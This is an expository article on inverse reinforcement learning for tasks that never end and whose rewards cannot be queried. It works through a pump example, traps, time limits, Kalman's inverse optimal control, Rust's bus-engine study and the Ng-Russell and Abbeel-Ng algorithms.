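# Inverse reinforcement learning when tasks do not end and rewards cannot be queried

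## Inverse reinforcement learning and tasks that never end

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A learner observes an expert, which may be a person, an animal or an existing control system, and looks for a reward function that the expert's behaviour maximises over the long run. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind takes further tuning. Recordings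 of real drivers doing all of this already exist, and a learner could use them to infer the reward function instead.

Much of the theory was developed for tasks that finish and start again, such as a game or a flight manoeuvre, but many tasks that people would like to hand over don't work this way. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give the examples of inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management, where nobody can reset the world to an earlier state. The learner has a single stream of experience, and its mistakes may be permanent. If nobody can look up the reward either, the learner also gets no score for its actions. How much of inverse reinforcement learning still applies under those conditions depends on assumptions that its definitions only partly state. A very small example shows most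 of them.

### A pump and its value

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

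Suppose a pump has two states, working and broken. While it works, its owner can choose "service", which earns 0.8 and keeps it working, or "run", which earns 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. A broken pump stays broken and earns 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with each further step into the future weighted down by another factor of γ:

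$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Always servicing the pump earns 0.8 per step, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. An owner who always runs the pump gets 1 now and has a 0.9 probability of still having a working pump at the next step. If V is the value of always running a working pump, that next step is worth V discounted by 0.9. So V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Always servicing is therefore better than always running, at least at this discount factor.

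The policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state, gives the same figure. Always running keeps the pump in the working state for about 53 per cent of discounted time, and 53 per cent of 10 is 5.3. Occupancies will be useful later because an observer who cannot see rewards can still see where the expert spends its time.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In the inverse problem, the observer doesn't know the owner's reward and has to infer it. The observer knows that the pump has two states and two actions and that running it breaks it one time in ten, and sees the owner service it day after day.

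Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pose the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the learner receives an MDP without its reward function and a set of the expert's trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward that best explains the trajectories. Most methods guess a reward, solve the MDP for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the guess.

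The central difficulty in Ng and Russell's paper is that too many rewards fit the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Even with that reward ruled out, many others remain. If the reward is fixed at 0.8 for servicing and 0 for a broken pump, always servicing is optimal as long as running once and then servicing is worth no more than 8. This means the reward for running plus 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 must not exceed 8. Any reward for running up to 1.52 therefore fits, including 0.5 and 1.5 as well as the true value of 1. Identifiability is the question of whether the data narrow the candidates to one reward, or at least to a set whose members agree on what to do. The candidates agree on this pump but may disagree on a slightly different one. If a new model breaks only 5 per cent of the time, a learner who believes the reward for running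 is 1.5 will run it and collect about 6.9 under the true reward, compared with 8 for servicing.

Behavioural cloning copies the owner without inferring a reward. It treats the recording as a list of examples, with states as inputs and actions as outputs, and fits a rule to them. For this pump the rule is "service", which works perfectly until something changes. If the owner gets a pump that breaks only 2 per cent of the time, running becomes the better policy, worth about 8.5. A learner with the right reward would recalculate and switch to running, but a clone would keep servicing. The reward carries over to a changed environment more readily than the policy does, which Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, give as one reason for studying the inverse problem.

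Copying has another weakness in long tasks. A small error takes the copier to a state that the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and it makes further errors. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016), like several other papers, discusses these cascading errors, and it argues that inverse reinforcement learning avoids them because it fits whole trajectories. But to judge a whole trajectory, the learner must know or find out what each action leads to, which a copier does not have to do.

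### What it means for a task to end

An episode is one run of a task from a fresh starting state to an end. A reset returns the environment to a starting state, undoing everything that happened. Episodes and resets usually occur together, and people confuse four different properties of a task when discussing them: whether it has a time limit, whether some event ends it, how far into the future the objective counts rewards, and whether anyone can reset the environment.

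A termination condition is an event in the environment that ends the episode, such as the player reaching the goal or the robot falling over. Sutton and Barto include it in the general formula by treating the end as a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. If a breakdown ended the episode in the pump example, always running would still be worth 5.26, because a finished episode and a broken pump both give no reward from then on. The owner's position would be different, however, because somebody brings a working pump after an episode ends.

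The new pump should matter to the owner only if its earnings count. If they do, and replacement is free, always running earns 1 at every step and is worth 10, more than servicing. If each replacement costs 2, the two policies tie. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated robots and Atari games. They took standard episodic tasks, kept the resets that follow a fall or a lost game, added a penalty for each reset, and counted the rewards before and after it. The learned policies led to more frequent resets but earned higher rewards, and they beat policies trained on the episodic versions when both were scored on the continuing version.

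A fixed time limit ends a run after a set number of steps, regardless of the agent's state. The simulated locomotion tasks that many researchers use include both kinds of ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that HalfCheetah, a running robot, stops only at its limit of 1,000 steps, while Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid also have a natural terminal condition. The limit may be part of the task or a convenience in training, and confusing the two changes what counts as good behaviour. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example. An agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a state it can't leave, where it receives −1 at every later step. If the task has a time limit, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. If it has no limit and γ = 0.9, jumping is worth 1 − 9 = −8, compared with 0 for staying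 put.

The pump example works the same way. If the owner knows that the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to service the pump until three steps remain and then run it. With three steps left, running gains 0.2 over servicing, which exceeds the expected loss of about 0.16 from a one-in-ten chance of losing the last two steps. With four left, the expected loss is 0.22, so servicing is still better. An observer who doesn't know about the deadline sees the owner service a working pump and later run it in the same condition. If the task never ended, both choices could be optimal only if they were equally good, which would require a reward of 1.52 for running, with the other rewards fixed as before. An observer who assumed an endless task would therefore overestimate the reward for running by about half.

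For learners that only train under a time limit, Pardo and colleagues propose a simple correction. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state as the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, a step known as bootstrapping. At a real termination the second term should be zero. At a timeout it should stay, because the task would have gone on:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a real termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including timeouts} \end{cases}$$

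With this change, a simulated hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes making this distinction between true terminal states and timeouts as standard practice.

An infinite discounted horizon is a property of the sum that the agent maximises, and it does not determine what happens in the world. For example, Sutton and Barto's task of balancing a pole on a cart can be treated as episodic, with a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, or as continuing, with a discount factor and a reward of −1 at each fall. In both versions the pole is reset to vertical after every failure. An objective can also include a partial ending when the environment does not reset. In the experiments in *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, each constraint violation reduces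 the weight of all later rewards, which acts like a partial ending in the objective, while the simulator continues without a reset.

The remaining factor, the absence of resets, is a fact about the world and causes most of the difficulty. Wan and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on five simulated tasks without resets, then added a small chance of a reset at each step. With resets, the final performance of one algorithm, SAC, improved by 1,384 per cent on Swimmer (a snake-like robot) and by 201 per cent on a task where a humanoid must stand up. On a pushing task, no algorithm gained as much as 2 per cent. The comparison uses the best of three reset probabilities, which somewhat overstates the benefit of resets, but the larger gains are far too big for that to explain.

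They traced the gain to two causes. The humanoid tended to get stuck in a small range of poorly rewarded postures, and a reset moved it out of them. In Swimmer, one joint angle could grow without limit, so without resets the learner kept drifting into readings it had never seen. When the researchers wrapped the angle into a fixed range, SAC improved by 1,027 per cent without any resets. A better description of the state can therefore provide some of the benefits of resets.

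Sutton and Barto, like Wan and colleagues, call a task continuing when the interaction does not break into separate episodes, even if resets occur inside it. In the strict sense, the one that matters for the pump, a continuing task has no termination condition and no resets.

### Traps

Wan and colleagues chose reset-free tasks in which the agent could get from any state to any other, apart from some transient states. They note that no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns if the agent cannot recover from its mistakes. They therefore widened the range of motion of Ant's legs so that it could right itself after flipping over, and left out Hopper, which cannot stand up again after a fall.

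A state like Hopper's fall or the broken pump is a trap, meaning that the value lost by entering it can never be recovered. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps through regret, the value lost compared with acting optimally from the start. An agent in a trap loses value at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to the time horizon. Her example has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent chooses it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that the actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, either first action leads to the trap in one of the two. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after it has chosen.

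Kosoy objects that existing theory avoids the problem in one of two ways. Some results assume that the environment contains no traps. Others work with episodes, so that either a reset removes the damage or the analysis scores each new episode from the state in which the earlier ones left the agent. Under the second kind of scoring, an agent can destroy the pump in the first episode and go unpenalized in later ones, because no agent could do better with a broken pump. She adds that algorithms with good guarantees across a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying everything. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with a spacecraft or a patient in surgery, and she doubts that a simulation will always capture enough of the physical world to stand in for them.

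### What the standard setup takes for granted

Inverse reinforcement learning makes many of the same assumptions. In the classical pipeline that Arora and Doshi describe, the learner receives a finite set of demonstrations and knows all the states, actions and transition probabilities. A few methods allow the transition probabilities to be unknown. Parr (2024), in the Brown University lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, also assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly so.

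The assumption of episodes is less explicit. The usual estimate of what the expert achieves averages the discounted totals from N recorded trajectories. This average is not very informative unless there are several trajectories that start from a common distribution of states, so someone must have reset the task N times. A pump that has run since 1998 supplies one trajectory. Cutting it into pieces gives more trajectories, but each piece starts where the last one stopped rather than after a reset.

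The third assumption is that the learner can get more data when it needs them. *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction in The Gradient, describes a procedure in which the learner estimates the environment from a teacher's trials, works out a policy and tries it in the real environment. If the result falls short, the learner adds the new trajectories to its data and starts again. The article rightly presents this as safer than random exploration, which would almost certainly crash a helicopter on its first flight. But the procedure still runs imperfect policies in the real environment, and it assumes that the learner can try again after a failure.

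"More data" can mean three things, and a setting may allow one and forbid another. In an environment query, the agent tries an action, in the world or in a simulator, to see what follows. In an expert query, it asks the expert what to do or lets the expert choose. In a reward query, it asks how good a state, an action or an outcome is. The Gradient's procedure averages the total reward of each trial, so it uses reward queries as well as environment queries. Kosoy's work treats the cases separately. In her essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, but may at any time let an advisor who knows both choose the action. The follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), keeps the advisor and lets the agent observe the reward directly.

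| Setting | Environment query | Expert query | Reward query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | yes | no | yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed recording, dynamics known | not needed | no | no |
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | yes, in the live environment | yes | no |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | yes, in the live environment | yes | yes |
| Fixed recording, dynamics unknown | no | no | no |

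The last column shows that the reward is missing in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning too, not just in continuing tasks. Without reward queries, the learner also cannot check its guess. Researchers usually can, because they build test problems with a reward they chose themselves. One common score, which Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error, compares the value of the expert's policy with the value of the learned policy under the true reward. They point out that it can therefore be used only in evaluations where the true reward is known. A learner in the field can only compare its behaviour with the expert's.

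Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This may be enough for a pump owner who wants the pump looked after exactly as before, but it is less useful to someone who plans to install a different pump.

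### Trying it out on the only pump

Finally, suppose the learner does not know how often running breaks the pump. With servicing worth 8, running is the better policy only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 2.8 per cent. The learner can quickly check this in a simulator that matches the real machine. A thousand trials of "run" produce around a hundred breakdowns, enough to estimate the probability at 10 per cent, give or take about two percentage points, and resetting the simulator undoes each breakdown.

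On the only pump, a single trial followed by careful servicing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 7.48 on average, which is 0.52 less than the 8 from careful servicing alone. Nine times in ten the learner gains 0.2, and one time in ten it ends up with 1 instead of 8. A single trial also teaches very little. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a breakdown is below 2.8 per cent, the learner needs 107 runs without one. A pump that breaks one time in ten has roughly a one in 80,000 chance of lasting that long, so the learner would almost always get its answer by breaking the pump, and could no longer use it.

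The learner can watch the owner without destroying any pumps. But if it knows neither the dynamics nor the reward, two different explanations fit years of consistent servicing. In the first, running the pump is harmless but gives the owner a lower reward, say 0.5. In the second, running the pump gives a reward of 1 but destroys it one time in ten. An expert query could help if the owner were willing to explain. With only the recording and the pump, the learner would have to run the pump to find out, and if the second explanation is true, each attempt has a one in ten chance of ending the task.

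## Inferring goals from unending control, 1964 to 1998

The earliest work on the inverse problem dealt with processes much like the pump, which run indefinitely under one fixed rule. In the early 1960s, control engineers could compute the best way to run a machine for a given cost, but they had trouble specifying the cost. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers trying one cost after another until the resulting controller looked good. The inverse problem is to start with a controller and find a cost that makes it optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion would make a given policy optimal and found answers in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis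 for one class of systems, with a cost that accumulates forever.

### Kalman's test

Kalman's systems are linear. The state x lists the system's deviations from its target, such as a temperature and a pressure, and it changes at a rate that depends linearly on x and on a single control u. The controller measures the whole state and responds in proportion to it, with gains k that never change. Deviations and control effort both cost something, in proportion to their squares. In present-day notation:

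$$\dot{x} = Fx + gu,\qquad u = -k^{\top}x,\qquad J = \int_0^{\infty}\left(x^{\top}Qx + r u^2\right)dt$$

F and g describe the system, Q and r set the penalties for deviation and effort, and J is the total cost, or negative reward. There is no discount factor, but J stays finite because a stable controller brings x back towards zero, after which little is added to the total. The ordinary problem is to find the best k for a given Q and r. Kalman took k as given and looked for every Q and r that would make it optimal.

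For some controllers there are none. Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a signal that oscillates at frequency ω, and subtracts the signal that comes back round. The result is the return difference. Kalman proved that a stable controller is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if the return difference has a size of at least one at every frequency:

$$\left|1 + k^{\top}(i\omega I - F)^{-1}g\right| \ge 1 \quad\text{for all } \omega$$

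Engineers already cared about this quantity because feedback divides the effect of small drifts in the components by it. A controller passes the test if feedback never makes the system more sensitive to these drifts.

A single state is enough to see how this works. Let x be the excess temperature of a chemical reactor that heats itself, so that it changes at the rate ax + u with a = 1, and let the operator cool it by u = −kx. Any gain above 1 keeps the reactor stable. If the lowest achievable cost from x onwards is px², the best u minimises the cost paid now plus the rate at which the future cost changes:

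$$qx^2 + ru^2 + 2px(ax+u)$$

The minimum is at u = −(p/r)x, so k = p/r. The minimum must also equal zero, because the future cost falls exactly as fast as the operator pays it. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = k(k-2a)$$

An operator with a gain of 3 therefore weights squared deviation three times as heavily as squared cooling. A gain of 1.5 also keeps the reactor stable, but it implies a weight of −0.75 on squared deviation, so the operator would have to prefer overheating. The frequency test gives the same result, since the squared return difference, (ω² + (k − a)²)/(ω² + a²), is at least one exactly when k(k − 2a) is not negative. A gain of 2 is the borderline case. It puts zero weight on deviation and is optimal only if the operator is separately required to bring the temperature back to target.

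The observer needs very little data for this, because the gain is the same at every moment and can be worked out from any stretch in which the temperature is off target. The gain is constant only because the process has no end. A known shutdown time would change the best gain, just as a deadline changed the best policy for the pump. With q = 3 and r = 1, the gain would be about 2.8 one unit of time before the end and about 1.8 half a unit before. An observer who took 1.8 for a permanent gain would conclude that no cost explains it.

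Even with the right horizon, an observer can recover only the ratio of q to r from the gain. With two state variables there are two gains but three numbers in Q, so a family of costs typically fits the same controller. The quadratic form is also an assumption. Obermayer and Muckler cite Sherman's 1958 result that, for Gaussian signals, the predictor that minimises squared error also minimises any other symmetric measure that grows with the size of the error, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour in such a task which of these measures the operator cares about. They add that if any loss function is allowed, even an unstable system is optimal for some loss function, which is the same problem that arises with a reward of zero everywhere.

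Obermayer and Muckler wanted to know what human operators optimise when they steer or track a target. They applied the inverse method to published mathematical models of such operators. The results were inconclusive, although some trends fitted the idea that people optimise. They also describe an earlier study by Leonard, which found that trained people came close to minimising squared tracking error, except in aileron control in a simulated F-80 aircraft. There, the subject had controlled the ailerons loosely to concentrate on pitch, a choice that a criterion scoring each axis separately cannot represent.

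### Harold Zurcher's engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when each bus should get a new or rebuilt engine. Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. They include 124 engine replacements, on average after more than five years and about 216,000 miles. In a footnote, Rust describes his task as the "inverse" of the usual one, since he infers the objective and the process by which engines wear from the observed states and decisions.

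In his model, x is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x) this month, which covers maintenance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs RC plus c(0) and resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher minimises the expected discounted cost over an infinite horizon.

The best rule in the simplest version is to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher's replacements came anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Rust did not treat this variation as error on Zurcher's part. He assumed that Zurcher knew things the records omit, such as a driver's report or a shortage of free service bays, and he added a random term to the payoff of each option to stand for them. With a suitable distribution for these terms, the probability of replacement is

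$$P(x) = \frac{e^{v_1(x)}}{e^{v_0(x)}+e^{v_1(x)}}$$

where v₀ and v₁ are the values of keeping and replacing, including everything that follows. The likelihood of one bus's record multiplies the probability of each decision i by the probability of each new odometer reading:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{t} P(i_t\mid x_t;\theta)\; p(x_t\mid x_{t-1}, i_{t-1};\theta)$$

Rust estimated the mileage probabilities directly from odometer readings. To estimate the costs, he used an inner routine that solved the whole decision problem for each guess and an outer routine that adjusted the guess to raise the likelihood. Each evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Inverse reinforcement learning later used much the same loop.

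He fitted the model to 104 of the newer buses. Choices reveal only relative costs, so he converted them into dollars using the company's actual bill for an engine, which was $9,499 for the newest buses and $7,513 for a group bought in 1975. Assuming that costs rise linearly with mileage, the monthly cost of a bus in the newest groups rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles (his printed estimates multiply out to about $3.90), compared with $1.70 in the 1975 group. This faster rise explains why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though they cost about 25 per cent more to replace.

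The fit depends on the strong assumption that once Zurcher has next month's odometer reading, anything else he knew this month tells him nothing more about next month. Rust tested this and rejected it for the newest buses, though not for the 1975 group. Few buses ran past 300,000 miles, and cost curves that fitted the records about equally well implied very different behaviour beyond that point, from a steeply rising chance of replacement to a falling one. Ten years of records could not settle the choice, so Rust queried the expert, Zurcher, who picked the curves for which the chance levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month.

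Replacing an engine, which Rust calls regeneration, is a reset built into the task. Unlike a simulator reset, it is the expert's own choice and the company pays for it, so its timing is evidence about the reward. The model also contains no traps, because a worn engine can always be replaced at a price. (Zurcher told Rust that rebuilt engines were at least as good as new ones.) Each engine's life is therefore something like an episode, and a bus that runs for long enough passes through the same mileages repeatedly. This repetition would end if a failure were permanent, as when an owner's only pump breaks beyond repair. Rust points out that, if the model is right, his estimates for a single decision maker converge on the true values as the number of months grows.

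The reset restores only the engine. The company moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes, which Rust left out to keep the model simple. Researchers still use the bus problem as a test case. The software package econirl (2026) simulates 500 buses for 80 periods each, whereas Rust had only Zurcher's written records.

### The discount factor

Rust fixed the discount factor instead of estimating it. His main results use 0.9999 a month, and changing this to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit. Zurcher would wait longer to replace an engine if a new one cost more or if he cared less about the future, so these explanations are hard to tell apart from his records. When Rust did try estimating the factor, it drifted towards 1. He thought this might be rounding error, or a sign that Zurcher was minimising the long-run average cost, which is what the discounted problem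 becomes as the factor approaches 1.

Rust could still compare a discount factor of 0.9999 with one of zero, which would mean that Zurcher ignored the future. When Rust assumed a straight-line cost, 0.9999 fit better, with a log-likelihood of −300.3 compared with −306.6 (higher is better). But when he let the cost curve take any shape, both discount factors gave exactly the same log-likelihood, −261.641, so the evidence that Zurcher looked ahead came from the assumed shape of the curve. Rust also ruled out zero because it made the costs implausible. For the 1975 buses, his conversion to dollars would have the monthly cost rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, instead of $1.70. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reproduced Rust's estimates and tests after resolving some discrepancies in the data.

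Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, work out exactly how much the observer has to assume in models of this kind. Even an observer who knows the probability of every choice in every state and how the states change cannot recover the payoffs without first fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other options then fits the data, though different assumptions would give a different set that fits just as well. They prove this for two periods and note that the argument extends to any finite number.

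The same thing happens in the endless bus problem. The log of the odds of keeping an engine equals v₀ − v₁, the total advantage of keeping it. To find the immediate advantage, u₀ − u₁, the observer has to remove the part that lies in the future. Since every replacement leads to the same new engine, the replacement probabilities are enough to calculate it:

$$u_0(x)-u_1(x) = \ln\frac{1-P(x)}{P(x)} + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[\ln P(x')\mid \text{keep}] - \mathbb{E}[\ln P(x')\mid \text{replace}]\Big)$$

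Here x′ is next month's mileage. Suppose Zurcher replaces a new engine with probability 0.1 per cent and an old one with probability 5 per cent, and that neither figure changes much within a month. For the new engine, keeping and replacing lead to the same mileage, so the bracket is zero and the advantage of keeping it is ln 999, or 6.9, which is the price of an engine. For the old engine, the first term is 2.9 and the bracket is 3.9. Different values of γ can then predict the same replacements but imply very different running costs. If γ = 0, keeping the old engine saves a net 2.9, so its extra running costs must be 4.0, or 57 per cent of the price of an engine, every month. If γ = 0.9999, keeping it saves a net 6.86, so the extra costs are 0.05 a month, or 0.7 per cent of the price.

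Assuming that the process ends does not help much. Magnac and Thesmar show that if one option leads to a state with no further choices, the observer can test that assumption against the data but learns nothing new about the payoffs. Known values at a final date are not enough either, because the observer still has to assume the reference payoffs in every period. The observer can recover the discount factor from a pair of states in which an option has the same current value but different prospects. For example, two engines might cost the same to run this month, but Zurcher knows that one will wear faster. If he treats them differently, the reason must be their future costs, and the size of the difference gives the discount factor.

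### Russell's version of the problem

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the question of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour to machine learning. The observer receives measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment only "if available".

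Kalman's analysis required a model, since the same gain implies different costs in different reactors. Rust could work without one because odometer readings showed how mileage builds up and he assumed how replacing an engine would change it. An observer who knows only that the pump's owner always services it has no comparable data or assumption to work from.

The variety of circumstances in a record matters as much as its length. Kalman needed little variety because in a linear system a gain measured on a small deviation also holds for a large one. Rust's data had more, since replacing a worn bus engine reset its mileage, and his linear cost function covered the mileages that engines seldom reached. Without a known form for the reward or the policy, an observer can infer preferences only in the states a steady process visits, however long it runs.

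Russell's list neither requires the task to end nor includes the agent's answers to questions. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began with the case where the observer knows the entire policy, and solved it as a linear programme.

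## The standard setup takes shape, 2000 to 2010

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observer knows the expert's entire policy, including what the expert would do in states it never reaches. This let them describe every reward that fits the policy using only matrix algebra. Over the next ten years, researchers replaced the full policy with recordings of behaviour. Many of their methods needed to run policies of the learner's choice from a fresh start, which Kalman's and Rust's methods did not.

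### Every reward that fits

Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state. Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state. The value of following the expert is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP_{a₁}V. This rearranges to V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by the inverse sums the expected discounted rewards over the infinite future.

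The expert's action is optimal if no other action leads to a better next state on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, derives this directly from the definition of an optimal policy. Every action earns the same reward in the current state, so that reward drops out of the comparison and leaves P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

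$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\succeq\; 0\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The symbol ⪰ means the inequality holds in every state. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies it because each row of P_{a₁} − P_a sums to zero, which makes the left side zero.

For the pump, let the reward be R_w while it works and R_b once it has broken. The owner always services it, so at γ = 0.9 the two states are worth 10R_w and 10R_b. Running the pump breaks it one time in ten, so the condition becomes 0.1 × (10R_w − 10R_b) ≥ 0, or R_w ≥ R_b. The observer learns only that the owner likes a working pump at least as much as a broken one. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include the extra 0.2 that running the pump earns.

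The 0.1 in that calculation is the chance that running breaks the pump. The owner never runs it, so the observer must have learned this figure elsewhere. The condition uses the transition probabilities of every action, including those the expert avoids, so applying it means assuming the dynamics are known. If running were harmless, the left side would be zero for any reward, and the observer would learn nothing about the reward from the owner's choice.

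To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell solve a linear programme:

$$\max_R \;\sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1$$

subject to the condition above and a limit on the size of each reward. The first term is the gap between the expert's action and the next best one. The second is a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. With a limit of 1, the programme for the pump maximises (R_w − R_b) − λ(|R_w| + |R_b|). If λ is below 1, the answer is 1 for a working pump and −1 for a broken one. If λ is above 1, the answer is zero for both, which is the degenerate reward that the method was meant to avoid. The gap and the penalty are heuristics, and The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell thought others might serve as well.

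Cevher's *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* raises two practical problems: the programme has a constraint for every combination of state and action, and the observer may have only sampled trajectories instead of the full policy. But the programme requires no episodes or experiments. The broken pump is a trap in this model, and it does no harm because nobody runs experiments.

### From a policy to recordings

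Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories. It describes each state by features, such as the speed of a car, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s). The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. The learner averages these totals over the expert's recorded runs, and then repeats three steps:

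1. Run each candidate policy many times from the same starting state and average its feature totals. The first candidate is random.
2. Use a linear programme to find the weights under which the expert beats the candidates by the largest margin.
3. Find the optimal policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, and add it to the candidates.

(The Gradient lists rewards among the recorded data, which must be a slip, since a learner that had them would have nothing to infer.)

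Step 1 consists of environment queries and needs a reset before each run. A random policy for the pump chooses "run" half the time, so the pump lasts about 20 steps on average. A hundred long runs would therefore destroy about a hundred pumps. In a simulator this takes only computing time, though later work treats even that as worth reducing. In the Brown University lecture, Parr judges the original algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

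### Matching the expert's features

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng based their guarantee of near-expert performance on a policy's feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

where the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution D. If every state has a feature of its own, μ is the occupancy multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The value of the policy is w·μ(π), where w holds the unknown weights. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, then their values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1.

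The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, keeps a running point μ̄ and moves it towards the expert's feature expectations μ_E:

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if its length is at most ε.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
4. Compute or estimate that policy's feature expectations.
5. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new expectations, then return to step 2.

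Step 2 needs a set of expert trajectories that start from D. In step 3, the learner has to solve a new, complete reinforcement learning problem on every pass. Step 4 needs either the transition probabilities or more simulated runs, also starting from D.

On the pump example, the algorithm stops after one pass. One feature counts steps spent servicing a working pump, and the other counts steps spent running it. The owner's feature expectations are (10, 0), and those of a learner that starts by always running the pump are (0, 5.26). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (10, −5.26). The best policy for these weights is always to service the pump, which matches the owner exactly. The true rewards were 0.8 for servicing and 1 for running, so running would be better on a pump that never breaks, but a learner with these weights would still service it. The result is therefore as tied to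 this particular pump as a behavioural clone would be.

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with k features, the number of passes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ε is the error as a fraction of that maximum. If that fraction is fixed, the bound on the number of passes does not depend on the discount factor γ, though each pass may take longer when γ is closer to 1.

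They also give a number of expert trajectories that is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With 15 features, a proportional error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the bound comes to about 19,000 trajectories, each from an independent start. It is conservative, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

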